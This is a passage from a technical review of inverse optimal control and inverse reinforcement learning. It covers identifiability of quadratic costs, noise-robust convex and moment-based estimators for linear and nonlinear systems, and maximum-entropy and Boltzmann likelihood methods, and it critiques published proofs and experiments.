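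Zhang and Ringh give a necessary and sufficient condition for this ambiguity. They derive from it that Q is always identifiable when there are as many independent controls as states, but that no strictly positive definite Q is identifiable when there are fewer controls. Their condition also implies that the costs sharing a gain with such a Q form a family of dimension (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. For 12 states and 4 controls, the family has dimension 36, while Q has 78 free entries.

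A finite horizon removes the ambiguity because the final position is no longer negligible. In the cart example, the extra terms add up to α times the change in squared position from start to end, so the demonstrator adjusts the last few controls. The effect on the gain shrinks by a factor of about four with each step back from the end. A long trajectory therefore identifies α in theory, but nearly all the information about α is in the last few steps.

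The ambiguity matters if the analyst wants to predict behaviour in a different system, because two cost functions that fit the original behaviour equally well can give different predictions there. Suppose each unit of velocity moved the cart by two units instead of one. The optimal control would be about −1.57s − 0.35z under α = 0 and −1.62s − 0.38z under α = 1.

### Fitting whole trajectories

Zhang and colleagues handle noisy records by applying the prediction-fitting approach of Aswani, Shen and Siddiq to whole trajectories of states or controls that begin from a known state. They prove that the resulting estimate of Q is consistent. The theorem requires the finite-horizon conditions above, zero-mean noise with finite variance, and starting states in every direction.

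The printed proof has a gap. It relies on two different costs producing different closed-loop matrices at the first step, but the identifiability theorem guarantees only that the matrices differ at some step. With two states and one control, the first gain contains two numbers and Q contains three, so different costs can produce the same first gain. The conclusion still holds. Both costs predict the same states up to the first step at which the matrices differ, and those states still cover every direction, so the predictions must differ at the next step.

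Like other prediction-fitting estimators, this one requires an exact input, the starting state, but not the noise covariance. The theorem assumes no process noise, but the argument extends to systems with process noise because, in a linear system, past disturbances add a zero-mean error to each state that is independent of the starting state.

The estimator's weakness is computational. Its loss is non-convex because the predicted trajectory depends on Q through the inverse of a large matrix that contains Q. The loss is non-convex even in the scalar case with a single exact transition. There, the squared prediction error is zero at the true q, rises as q increases, and then levels off because the predicted next state approaches zero. A convex function cannot level off once it has started to rise. The loss is almost flat at very large q, so a solver that starts there would make little progress.

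The consistency theorem applies to the global minimum, which a local solver may miss. Zhang and colleagues used a general-purpose nonlinear solver and always started from the identity matrix. They simulated 200 random systems with two states and one control, with 200 trajectories of 50 time points for each system. The relative error in Q generally decreased as they used more trajectories, and they report that their method outperformed the residual method of Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd. These results suggest that local minima did little harm in small problems, but the simulations didn't include systems with more states.

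Other researchers avoid the search by estimating the gain and then solving for Q, as in the scalar regressions above. Zhang and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for finite horizons because the number of gains grows with the horizon. With 12 states, 4 controls and 79 control steps, the analyst would have to estimate 3,792 numbers to find the 78 in Q. The method also doesn't require the estimated gains to be those of an optimal regulator, so they may not correspond to any cost.

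### The convex estimator

Zhang and Ringh obtain a convex problem by replacing the Riccati equation with an inequality. Their model includes a known constant drift in the dynamics and an unknown linear term in the cost. The argument is easier to follow without these two terms.

If Pₜ gives the true lowest cost from time t onwards, no control can do better. With R equal to the identity, this means that

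xᵀPₜx ≤ xᵀQx + uᵀu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀPₜ₊₁(Ax + Bu) for every x and u.

Process noise adds the same constant to both sides, so it cancels. The right side minus the left is a quadratic function of u and x, with the matrix

| | u | x |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | I + BᵀPₜ₊₁B | BᵀPₜ₊₁A |
| **x** | AᵀPₜ₊₁B | Q + AᵀPₜ₊₁A − Pₜ |

The inequality holds for every x and u exactly when this matrix, denoted Hₜ, is positive semidefinite. Its entries are linear in the unknowns Q, Pₜ and Pₜ₊₁, so the condition is convex. In the infinite-horizon scalar example, the condition becomes q(1 + p) ≥ p², which describes the region on and above the curve q = p²/(1 + p).

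The Riccati equation also requires that for every x, some control makes the two sides equal. In the scalar example, this allows only points on the curve, which is not a convex set. Zhang and Ringh drop this requirement. The matrices Pₜ may then understate the lowest possible cost, and the constraints alone do little to determine Q, so the objective function has to make the solution satisfy the Riccati equation.

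That function is the average gap between the two sides of the inequality at the demonstrator's own states and controls, added up over time. The constraint prevents it from being negative, and it is zero at the truth, where the demonstrator's control is optimal. The sum equals the expected cost of the demonstrated behaviour under Q minus a lower bound on the minimum cost. The method therefore minimises suboptimality, as the variational-inequality method of Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis does. It avoids the bias because Zhang and Ringh subtract the contribution of the noise:

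- The term uᵀu contains no unknowns, so they drop it. The analyst doesn't need to record the controls.
- The vector Ax + Bu is the next state minus the process noise. Its average contribution is E[xₜ₊₁ᵀPₜ₊₁xₜ₊₁] − tr(Pₜ₊₁Σ_w), where Σ_w is the covariance of the process noise and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
- The records are y = x + v, so E[xᵀPx] is E[yᵀPy] − tr(PΣ_v), where Σ_v is the covariance of the measurement noise.

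The result is linear in the unknowns. Minimising a linear function while keeping certain matrices positive semidefinite is a semidefinite programme, and standard solvers find its global minimum.

### Why the truth is the only solution

A feasible cost other than the true one might also bring the average gap to zero. Zhang and Ringh rule this out as follows.

1. They split the gap at each step into two parts that cannot be negative. One measures the difference between the demonstrator's control and the best control under the candidate, weighted by I + BᵀPₜ₊₁B. The other is xᵀSₜx, where Sₜ is the amount by which the candidate violates the Riccati equation.
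2. The total is zero at the truth, so any other solution must make both parts zero at every step.
3. The starting states vary in every direction, and so do all later states. The average of xᵀSₜx can then be zero only if Sₜ is zero. The solution therefore satisfies the Riccati equation, even though the programme doesn't impose it.
4. If the weighting matrix is positive definite, the candidate's best control must equal the demonstrator's. The two costs then share the gain at every step, and identifiability makes them the same cost.
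5. If the weighting matrix is singular, they mix the candidate with the truth. In a convex problem, a mixture of two solutions is also a solution. The mixture has a positive definite weighting matrix, so by step 4 it must equal the truth, and so must the candidate.

The last step matters because their model allows Q to be indefinite, so the demonstrator may gain from keeping the state far from zero in some directions, and an optimal control may not exist. With positive definite R and the conditions on A and B, an optimum exists exactly when R + BᵀPₜ₊₁B is positive definite at every step. If an optimum exists for the longest horizon, one also exists for every shorter horizon.

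As printed, the semidefinite programme contradicts this generality because it requires every Pₜ to be positive semidefinite and sets the last one equal to Q, which would exclude an indefinite Q. The restriction is probably a mistake, since the proof and the simulations only make sense without it.

In practice, the analyst replaces the expected products of states with averages over recorded trajectories. As with prediction fitting, the estimates of Q and the linear term are then consistent because a uniform law of large numbers holds and the minimiser is unique. Zhang and Ringh also bound the size of the unknowns. The bound can be arbitrarily large, but it must include the true values.

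Only the sums of the recorded states and their products enter the programme, so its size doesn't grow with the number of trajectories. In the first simulation, with 12 states, 4 controls and up to 80 time points, the programme has 7,370 unknowns, and a laptop solved it in 4.85 seconds. The relative error for one random system was 0.035 after 50,000 trajectories.

The second simulation tests convergence. An evader moves in two dimensions and benefits from distance to a pursuer, so the true Q is −0.1 times the identity. The pursuer moves at a constant velocity that the evader can foresee, which the model treats as known drift. The pursuer estimates the evader's cost from noisy records of the distance between them. Zhang and Ringh repeated the experiment 100 times with up to 50,000 trajectories. The mean relative error shrank roughly like M^(−0.48), where M is the number of trajectories, and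 its standard deviation like M^(−0.55). They suspect that the true rate is 1/√M but leave the proof to future work.

The simulated horizons in this example have at most 20 time points. If the Riccati recursion continues with the same numbers, the existence condition fails at 51 time points. Over such a long horizon, the reward for fleeing grows faster than the effort, and no best control exists.

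The simulations support the theorem, but they use a lot of data. If the error in the 12-state problem also shrinks like 1/√M, 500 trajectories would give a relative error of about 0.35.

### Targets and horizons of different lengths

People who repeat a task rarely take the same amount of time on each attempt. Zhang and Ringh treat the length of each trajectory as random and align the trajectories at the end rather than the start. The gain depends on the time left, so this alignment groups the steps at which the demonstrator used the same gain.

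The method requires the record to end when the demonstrator's horizon ends. Suppose the scalar demonstrator with q = 1 is in the middle of a long task and uses a gain of 0.618. An analyst who mistakes the last recorded step for the end of the task would solve q/(1 + q) = 0.618 and conclude that q is 1.618.

The linear cost term allows for tracking, in which the demonstrator tries to keep the state near a target r instead of zero. Expanding the cost ½(x − r)ᵀQ(x − r) gives ½xᵀQx − (Qr)ᵀx plus a constant, so the linear coefficient is −Qr. If the target is constant but unknown, the estimator recovers both Q and this coefficient, which determine r if Q is invertible. If Q is singular, the component of r in its null space has no effect on behaviour, and no method can recover it.

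Zhang and Ringh state that their results also cover a target that changes over time if the analyst knows its path, as in a rehabilitation exercise where a patient follows a reference movement. An earlier conference version of their work considered such exercises with horizons of random length, but did not include measurement noise or indefinite costs.

An unknown moving target that can take any path adds n unknowns at every step, while the demonstrator's behaviour reveals only m control offsets. With fewer controls than states (m < n), many paths produce the same behaviour. The analyst would need to restrict the path, for example by assuming that the target moves at a constant speed or that only positions have targets.

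### Averaged costs over long horizons

The finite-horizon programme has a separate matrix Pₜ for every time point, so it becomes large when a task is long or the sampling is fine. Zhang and Ringh propose the averaged-cost problem as an approximation, which has a single P and therefore only 156 unknowns for 12 states, however long the trajectories are.

The estimator uses the same inequality and the same corrections for noise. In the scalar example, suppose the system has reached a steady state, in which the variance of the state no longer changes. The programme then minimises

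q·Var(x) − p·Var(w), subject to q(1 + p) ≥ p².

The minimum lies on the curve q = p²/(1 + p), at the point where the curve's slope equals Var(w)/Var(x). The slope is 1 − (1 − k)². In the steady state, the true gain satisfies Var(w)/Var(x) = 1 − (1 − k)², so the solution has the correct gain. With one state and one control, it also has the correct cost.

When there are fewer controls than states, many cost functions yield the true gain, and all of them minimise the objective in the limit. The usual consistency proof requires a unique minimiser, so Zhang and Ringh instead prove that every minimiser yields the true gain, and then that the gain calculated from the estimate converges to the true gain in probability. They don't claim that the estimate of Q converges.

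In the cart example, the costs that produce the true gain form a segment from α = 0 to α = 1. The sampled objective is linear, so its random error will generally make one end of this segment optimal. Another sample may make the other end optimal, so the estimated cost can keep jumping between the ends while the estimated gain converges. An analyst who reports the cost should therefore report the whole family of costs that share the estimated gain. The gain is enough to predict the demonstrator's behaviour in the same system.

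### What the convex estimators assume

The theorem for the finite-horizon estimator relies on conditions that an analyst would have to justify for real data:

- **Known dynamics.** The analyst must know A, B and any drift. In the scalar example, an analyst who believes that A is 0.9 instead of 1 will estimate q as 0.89.
- **Known noise covariances.** The noise is white, and the analyst knows the covariances of both the process noise and the measurement noise.
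- **R equal to the identity.** With one control, this only fixes the scale of the cost. With several, it assumes that the analyst knows their relative costs.
- **Varied starting states.** For every horizon length that occurs, the starting states must cover every direction.
- **A long enough horizon.** The longest horizon must have at least n + 1 time points and occur with positive probability, and the analyst must know its length.

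The averaged-cost estimator requires no condition on the horizon, but it does require a positive semidefinite Q that, together with the dynamics, makes every part of the state affect the cost.

The condition on R is less restrictive than it looks, because if R is known and positive definite, the analyst can rescale the controls to make it the identity. However, an error in the relative costs of the controls causes an error in the estimate of Q. Suppose two separate scalar systems both have q = 1, but the control cost is four times as high in the second. An analyst who assumes equal control costs will conclude that the demonstrator puts only a quarter as much weight on the second state.

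The noise covariances can matter much more. The objective contains the products of each recorded state with itself, but no products of successive states. This keeps it linear, but it also means that the estimator ignores how strongly each state depends on the previous one. In the steady-state scalar example, all the information about the gain comes from comparing the variance of the states with the assumed variance of the noise:

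| Assumed process-noise variance (true value 1) | Limit of the estimate of q (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.31 |
| 1.2 | no finite minimum |

If the analyst models the process noise correctly but ignores measurement noise that makes up 20% of the recorded variance, the estimate converges to about 0.34. The instrumental-variable estimate would be correct in all these cases, because it uses the correlation between successive records and does not require knowing either noise variance.

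Widely spread starting states make the convex estimator less sensitive to wrong covariances. Suppose each trajectory has a single step and the variance of the starting states is 100 times the steady-state variance. An assumed process-noise variance of 1.1 changes the estimate of q only to about 1.007, because most of the variation in the next state comes from the starting state. The first simulation in Zhang and Ringh's finite-horizon paper uses widely spread starting states, but neither of the paper's simulations tests wrong covariances.

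## Nonlinear control systems

For linear systems with quadratic costs, the lowest future cost is a quadratic function of the state, and the best control is a linear one. The convex estimator for linear systems relies on both facts, and neither holds when the dynamics are nonlinear. When a motor balances a pendulum, for example, the effect of a push depends on the cosine of the angle, and there is generally no formula for the best push.

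Fitting predicted trajectories can still be consistent, but a solver may not find the right answer. Suppose a demonstrator's best action is a = θ, with θ between 0 and 2.7, and the action moves the system to the state a + sin(3a), which the analyst records with noise. If the true θ is 2.6, the records average 3.60, and no other θ predicts this value. But a solver that starts at θ = 0 and takes small steps that reduce the loss will stop at θ ≈ 0.64. The predicted state there is 1.58, and any small change in θ moves it further from 3.60. More data don't help, because the expected loss has the same local minimum.

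Rickenbach and colleagues face this problem when they estimate actions and weights jointly. With nonlinear dynamics, their optimization problem is no longer convex in the actions even when the weights are fixed, and they can ensure only a local optimum. The single-level method of Bečanović and colleagues speeds up the search, but the conditions it imposes don't guarantee that the fitted trajectory is optimal.

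*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) obtains a convex problem by working with the distribution of states and actions instead of individual trajectories. Its method requires exact records. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends the method to noisy records.

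### Occupation measures

Both papers consider a demonstrator who minimises the expected sum of αᵗℓ(xₜ, aₜ) over an infinite horizon, where xₜ is the state and aₜ is the action at time t. The cost ℓ is a weighted sum of known features, and the discount factor α, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. The occupation measure describes how often each state and action occur together, with time t weighted by αᵗ. Its moments are the weighted averages of powers and products of x and a, such as x², xa and a⁴.

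For example, let α be 0.9 and suppose the state starts at 1 and halves at every step. If the weights sum to 1, the first moment of the state is 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) ≈ 0.18, and the second is 0.1/(1 − 0.225) ≈ 0.13. For a cost of qx² + ra², the demonstrator's total discounted cost is ten times qE[x²] + rE[a²], so the analyst can calculate it from the second moments of the state and action without the trajectory.

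The total cost is linear in the occupation measure, even when the dynamics are nonlinear. The constraints imposed by the dynamics are also linear in it, because the distribution of the next state is an average of the known transition probabilities, weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs. The forward problem is therefore a linear programme with infinitely many unknowns. Its optimality conditions are both necessary and sufficient, whereas the KKT conditions for a nonlinear trajectory are only necessary.

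### Estimating the cost and the value function together

The multiplier in this linear programme is the value function V(x), the lowest expected discounted cost from state x onwards. For a candidate cost ℓ and a candidate V, define the gap

ψ(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) + αE[V(x′)] − V(x),

where x′ is the next state. With the true value function, the gap is the extra cost of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. Wang and colleagues choose ℓ and V together to minimise the average gap over the demonstrator's states and actions, subject to two constraints:

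- The gap is at least zero for every possible state and action. V then never exceeds the lowest cost that is achievable under ℓ.
- The integral of the gap over all possible states and actions is at least 1. This excludes a cost that is zero or constant.

If the average gap is zero, the demonstrator achieves the lower bound V, so the behaviour is globally optimal under ℓ. Finite records are enough to test this over an infinite horizon because the gap is never negative, so it averages zero over the whole horizon exactly when it averages zero over records that cover the same states.

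The semidefinite estimator for linear systems uses the same kind of inequality with a quadratic V. Here V can have any shape, so the method approximates both V and ψ by polynomials. It enforces the first constraint through sums of squares, since a polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative. In the scalar regulator with A = B = R = q = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is about 2.43(a + 0.588x)², a square that is zero only at the optimal control, a = −0.588x. For states and actions confined to a box, a theorem by Putinar gives every strictly positive polynomial a similar representation. The resulting problem is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum without solving the forward problem.

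### Correcting the moments for noise

Once ψ is a polynomial, its average over the data depends only on the moments of the occupation measure. Noise distorts these moments. For a record y = x + v with normal noise of variance σ²,

E[y²] = E[x²] + σ² and E[y⁴] = E[x⁴] + 6σ²E[x²] + 3σ⁴.

The analyst can solve such equations from the lowest power upwards. The first equation gives E[x²], and substituting it into the second gives E[x⁴]. This method generalises the errors-in-variables correction, which only subtracts a variance. The analyst must know the whole noise distribution, or at least its moments up to the degree of the polynomials. Noise at different times may be correlated, because each equation involves records from a single time.

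In the scalar regulator, suppose measurement noise makes up 20% of the recorded variance of the state and the analyst records the controls exactly. If the box of possible states and controls is wide and square, the uncorrected estimate of q relative to the control cost converges to about 0.59 instead of the true value of 1. With the corrected moments, the estimate converges to 1.

In the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues add a second set of equations, which use the known dynamics to relate the moments of the next state to the current moments. This gives more equations than unknowns, so they use the generalised method of moments, which finds the values that come closest to satisfying all the equations. This estimation problem amounts to weighted least squares and has a closed-form solution. They then insert the estimated moments into the convex problem for ℓ and V.

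The second set of equations is slightly wrong, because it approximates the dynamics by polynomials. The first set alone would give consistent estimates of the moments. Adding the second set may reduce random error, but it introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

### What the theorems guarantee

For exact records, Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that the average gap at the demonstrator's states and actions converges to zero with probability 1. The polynomial degrees must go to infinity first, followed by the number of trajectories. The theorem assumes that:

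- The analyst knows the transition probabilities, and these change smoothly with the state and action. This excludes deterministic systems.
- States and actions lie in a box, every action is available in every state, and the starting states cover the whole range of states.
- The demonstrator always takes the same optimal action in the same state.
- Some region of the box contains suboptimal actions.

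Wang and colleagues conclude that the demonstrated behaviour becomes nearly optimal under the estimated cost, which is weaker than estimation consistency. The estimated weights converge to the true ones only if no other weights, apart from positive multiples, make the behaviour optimal. In their example, a demonstrator always chooses a = 0, which is optimal whether the cost is a² or a⁴. Wang and colleagues leave the question of when the condition holds to future research. A constant term in the cost is never identifiable, because adding c to ℓ and c/(1 − α) to V leaves the gap unchanged.

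The 2026 paper drops the smoothness condition, so its theorem covers deterministic systems. The theorem also allows the demonstrator to randomise. It requires the noise to have a known distribution and to be independent of the states and actions. The records must also be long enough to cover every region of states the demonstrator would visit over the infinite horizon.

Under the noise assumption, Lemma 4.1 shows that the estimated moments converge in probability, but not necessarily to the true moments. The distance between their limit and the truth is at most

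C × (the largest error in the polynomial approximation of the dynamics).

With fixed polynomial degrees, the moments therefore converge to a point in a neighbourhood of their true values. More trajectories bring the estimate closer to that point but don't shrink the neighbourhood. Shrinking it requires a better approximation, which means a higher degree for ψ. The estimated cost would have the same limitation even with perfect moments, because the convex problem uses the same approximate dynamics and a polynomial V.

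Theorem 4.4 removes the neighbourhood by letting the number of trajectories go to infinity first, then the degree of ψ, then the degree of V, so that the average gap converges to zero. The proof treats C as fixed while the degree of ψ rises, but the formula for C contains matrices that grow with that degree, so this step needs more support. The problem does not affect the result if the dynamics and the cost features are polynomials, since the approximation error is then exactly zero from some finite degree onwards. For other dynamics, the error would have to shrink fast enough to more than offset any growth in C and in a second factor that depends on the degree.

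The paper concludes that the estimated cost converges to the true cost. The theorem doesn't establish this because it concerns only the gap. Convergence to the true cost also requires the cost to be identifiable, as it does with exact records.

### Experiments

Both papers test the methods on simulated systems with known weights. Since behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the cost, they rescale the true and estimated weight vectors to length 1 before comparing them. In the nonlinear systems, a numerical controller that plans 64 steps ahead provides the demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.9, costs beyond that point are discounted to about 0.1% of their value or less, so the controller's behaviour should be close to optimal.

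| Paper | System | Standard deviation of measurement noise | Trajectories | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Linear, two states | 0 | 128 of 4 steps | Concentrated near zero |
| 2025 | Temperature control, one state | 0 | 32 of 2 steps | Falls as the degrees rise |
| 2025 | Inverted pendulum, two states | 0 | About 100 of 1 step | About 0.05 or 0.02, depending on the degrees |
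| 2026 | Linear, two states | 0.05 | 256 of 10 steps | Standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115 for the two state weights |
| 2026 | Temperature control, one state | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | 512 of 4 steps | About 0.02 on average |

The pendulum simulation is deterministic, which violates an assumption of the 2025 theorem, but the method still works reasonably well. The error levels off at about 0.05 with lower polynomial degrees and at about 0.02 with higher ones. Even the smaller error could be twice as large as the weight on effort. The true weights are 100 on the squared angle, 10 on the squared velocity and 1 on effort, so the weight on effort is only about 0.01 after rescaling.

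Wang and colleagues also tested whether the estimated cost is useful outside the demonstrated conditions. They generated demonstrations from a pendulum on which gravity and the controls acted 5% more strongly than the analyst's model assumed, with starting angles between −2 and 2 radians. They then started the pendulum at 3 radians. A controller that minimised the estimated cost did better than behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. The published comparison shows a single test run.

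The linear experiment in the 2026 paper is a weak test of the noise correction. Its states and controls all range from −1 to 1, and all the records have the same noise variance. For a quadratic gap, the noise adds this variance times the sum of the coefficients of the squared terms. The normalisation fixes that sum at the solution, so the noise adds the same amount under every candidate that matters, and the method would have the same limit without the correction.

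The temperature experiment doesn't have this symmetry, because the demonstrator's targets are off-centre and the dynamics contain the fourth power of the temperature. The largest noise level corresponds to 10 degrees, while the starting temperatures have a standard deviation of about 30. In the runs in the table, the error first falls as the number of trajectories rises from 2 to 512, and then levels off. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence of statistical consistency, but a consistent estimate would keep improving. The plateau fits Lemma 4.1 better. V is quadratic in these runs, so the expected value at the next state has degree 8, while ψ has only degree 6.

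A further experiment supports this explanation. With noise of 0.05 and up to 1,024 trajectories, higher degrees gave lower errors when there were enough data, but made little difference in small samples. High moments are hard to estimate. With 10,000 observations of a normal variable with mean zero, the standard error is about 1.4% for the second moment but about 27% for the tenth.

Neither experiment in the 2026 paper includes an uncorrected version or a prediction-fitting method, so the results don't show how much the correction improves the estimate.

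### Growth with the dimension of the state

With n states, m controls and a gap of degree d, the polynomial ψ has (n + m + d)!/((n + m)! d!) coefficients. For one control, this gives:

| States | Degree 6 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 66 |
| 2 | 84 | 286 |
| 4 | 462 | 3,003 |
| 6 | 1,716 | 19,448 |
| 12 | 27,132 | 1,144,066 |

For a fixed degree d, the number of coefficients eventually grows like the d-th power of the number of variables, so doubling the variables multiplies the coefficient count by up to 64 at degree 6 and up to 1,024 at degree 10. With noisy records, the analyst also has to estimate a moment for almost every coefficient.

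A linear system with 12 states and 4 controls needs only a degree-2 polynomial, which has 153 coefficients. A degree-6 polynomial in the same variables has 74,613. The experiments in both papers have at most two states and one control. Wang and colleagues leave higher-dimensional systems, unknown dynamics and unrecorded controls to future work. The method would therefore need low polynomial degrees for a human arm or a walking robot, and more demonstrations would not reduce the resulting approximation error.

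## When the noise is in the demonstrator's own choices

Most of the estimators so far assume that the decisions are optimal and the errors are in the records. Fitting predictions can fail when the demonstrator makes the errors. Suppose the occupant in the thermostat example can't choose a setting above x = 1, the signal u is always 1 and the true θ is 1. The best choice is then 1, so every error is downward. If the choices follow the lower half of a normal distribution centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, they average about 0.60. A prediction-fitting estimator matches 1/θ to this average and converges to about 1.66. To do better, the analyst needs a model of how often the occupant makes errors of each size.

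### A probability for every choice

The most common such model is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to

exp(−β × cost).

The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0, all choices are equally likely, and as β grows, the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best option. If two options differ in reward by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. At any β above 0, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The half-normal choices in the example above follow this model with β = 4. If an analyst knows β and estimates θ by maximum likelihood, the estimate converges to the correct value of 1 as the number of demonstrations grows.

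Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same formula in a different way while studying taxi drivers' routes. They describe each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and look for a probability distribution over paths that gives the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions do this, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the matching condition allows. Under this distribution, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(θᵀf), where f is the vector of the path's features and θ is the vector of reward weights. Finding these weights is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated average features minus the predicted ones. If drivers average three left turns and the model predicts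 five, the next gradient step lowers the weight on left turns.

Economists had a similar model two decades earlier, called dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust applied in 1987 to a manager's decisions about replacing bus engines. Each option carries a random bonus or penalty that the decision-maker sees but the analyst doesn't. If these terms follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form. In this interpretation, the decision-maker makes no mistakes, and the choices look noisy only because the analyst lacks some of the decision-maker's information.

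When a demonstrator makes a sequence of choices, the inferred reward depends on whether the noise is modeled over whole paths or at each choice. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the Boltzmann formula applies to whole paths, each route has a probability of one third. If it applies to each turn, according to the value of the best continuation, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. If drivers followed the path model but an analyst fitted the turn-by-turn model with β = 1, the analyst would conclude that the separate route's reward is 0.69 lower than that of each of the others.

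The path model also needs care when actions have random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. For example, if the demonstrator chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 2 or −2 with equal probability, the approximation makes the probability of each option proportional to its average exp(reward). This average is 1 for the safe option and 3.76 for the gamble, so the demonstrator gambles 79% of the time. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this approximation by assuming that the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in its own choices. Under that model, the demonstrator gambles half the time.

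### Why maximum likelihood is consistent

Let p(y | u, θ) be the probability, or density, of the choice y under the model. For any candidate θ,

E[log p(y | u, θ₀)] − E[log p(y | u, θ)]

is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of choices and the candidate's. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the model is right and θ is identifiable, the true θ₀ is therefore the only maximiser of the expected log-likelihood. A uniform law of large numbers then makes the estimate approach θ₀, as it does in prediction fitting.

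This argument doesn't require the errors to average to zero, so it still holds for the occupant at the limit. But the analyst has to specify the whole distribution of choices, which least squares doesn't require.

### The likelihood in the running example

Now return to the thermostat set-up without limits, but let w be the occupant's own error instead of the logger's. The data look the same as before. Under the Boltzmann model, the cost ½θx² − ux makes the choice normally distributed, with mean u/θ and variance 1/(βθ). If the analyst sets β to 1, the negative log-likelihood of a record y is, apart from a constant,

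(θy − u)²/(2θ) − ½ log θ.

The first term is the suboptimality loss, which by itself gave an estimate of 0.894. The second appears because probabilities have to add up to 1. A small θ reduces the suboptimality loss of every mistake, but it also spreads the choices over a wider range and lowers the probability of each. The second term penalizes small θ for this.

The correction is exactly right when the choice noise has variance 1/θ, which is 1 in this example. The suboptimality loss alone would then give 0.707, while the likelihood gives 1. With the actual variance of 0.25, the correction is too large. The records scatter much less than β = 1 implies, and the estimator can only explain this by raising θ, so it converges to about 1.38. The result for other assumed values of β is:

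| Assumed β (true value 4) | Limit of the estimate of θ (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.935 |
| Very large | 0.894 |

Minimising suboptimality is thus the limiting case in which the analyst believes that the demonstrator hardly ever errs.

If the analyst estimates β together with θ, the estimates converge to β = 4 and θ = 1. For any fixed variance 1/(βθ), the likelihood is highest at the θ with the smallest squared prediction error, so in this problem maximum likelihood gives the same θ as prediction fitting, with the same standard error of 0.5/√n. Many applications get this result without mentioning β because they leave all the weights free. With the cost ½ax² − bux and β fixed at 1, both a and b converge to 4. Their ratio gives θ = 1, and their common size indicates how reliable the occupant is.

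### Computing the likelihood in larger problems

The main computational obstacle is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, because it involves every possible path. When the number of states is finite, a recursion working backwards from the end avoids listing the paths. But it has to visit every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. When transitions are deterministic and the reward is linear in the weights, the log-likelihood is concave, so a gradient method can find the global maximum.

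Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the likelihood for continuous control by looking only at the reward near the demonstration. They replace the reward with a quadratic function that has the same gradient g and the same matrix of second derivatives H at the recorded actions. The constant then has a formula, and the log-likelihood becomes

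½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of action variables. A reward scores well if the demonstration lies near a peak (a small gradient) and the peak is sharp (a strongly negative H). For the thermostat, the reward is ux − ½θx², so g = u − θy and H = −θ, and the formula reproduces the log-likelihood above exactly. Levine and Koltun's method is therefore close to violation minimisation, since it penalises the gradient at the recorded actions, but it includes the term that violation minimisation lacks.

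The approximation also lets the analyst assume only that each demonstration is near a local optimum. Levine and Koltun mention a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is too long. By linearising the dynamics, they can evaluate the formula in time proportional to trajectory length.

When the reward is not quadratic, the approximation can make the estimate inconsistent. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 has the cost ¼θx⁴. The estimate from the exact likelihood converges to θ, but the estimate from the approximate likelihood converges to 3θ. This case is extreme because the cost has no curvature at its minimum. When the cost is curved at its minimum and the choices stay close to that point, a quadratic fits the cost well near those choices and the error is small.

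*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the exact likelihood but avoids solving the forward problem anew for every candidate reward. It alternates between two steps that each take little computation. The first slightly improves the current policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state) under the current reward. The second compares a trajectory from this policy with a demonstrated one and adjusts the reward to favour what the demonstrator did. The policy has to adapt faster than the reward, or the comparison becomes misleading.

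Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within a tolerance ε of a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps. They show that if the reward is linear in its weights, the likelihood is concave and a stationary point is therefore a global maximum. If the reward is a neural network, the stationary point may be only a local maximum.

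This "finite-time" guarantee is stated in terms of computing steps rather than demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues sketch a bound for the average features that depends on the number of demonstrations. If each of K features lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality implies that with 1,000 independent demonstrations and 95% probability, every average is within 0.058 of its true value for K = 20 and within 0.075 for K = 2,000. The estimated weights can still be far off if changing the weights barely changes the average features.

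### Which rewards the choices reveal

The consistency argument relied on θ being identifiable, but in sequential problems many rewards can produce the same choices. The usual setting is a Markov decision process with discount factor γ, in which the demonstrator's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state.

Suppose a demonstrator can take a reward of 1 now or walk to another room and receive 1.5 there one step later. With γ = 0.9, walking is worth 1.35. It would be worth the same if the demonstrator received 1.35 for the walk itself and nothing in the other room, so we can't tell from the choices whether the demonstrator likes the walk or the destination.

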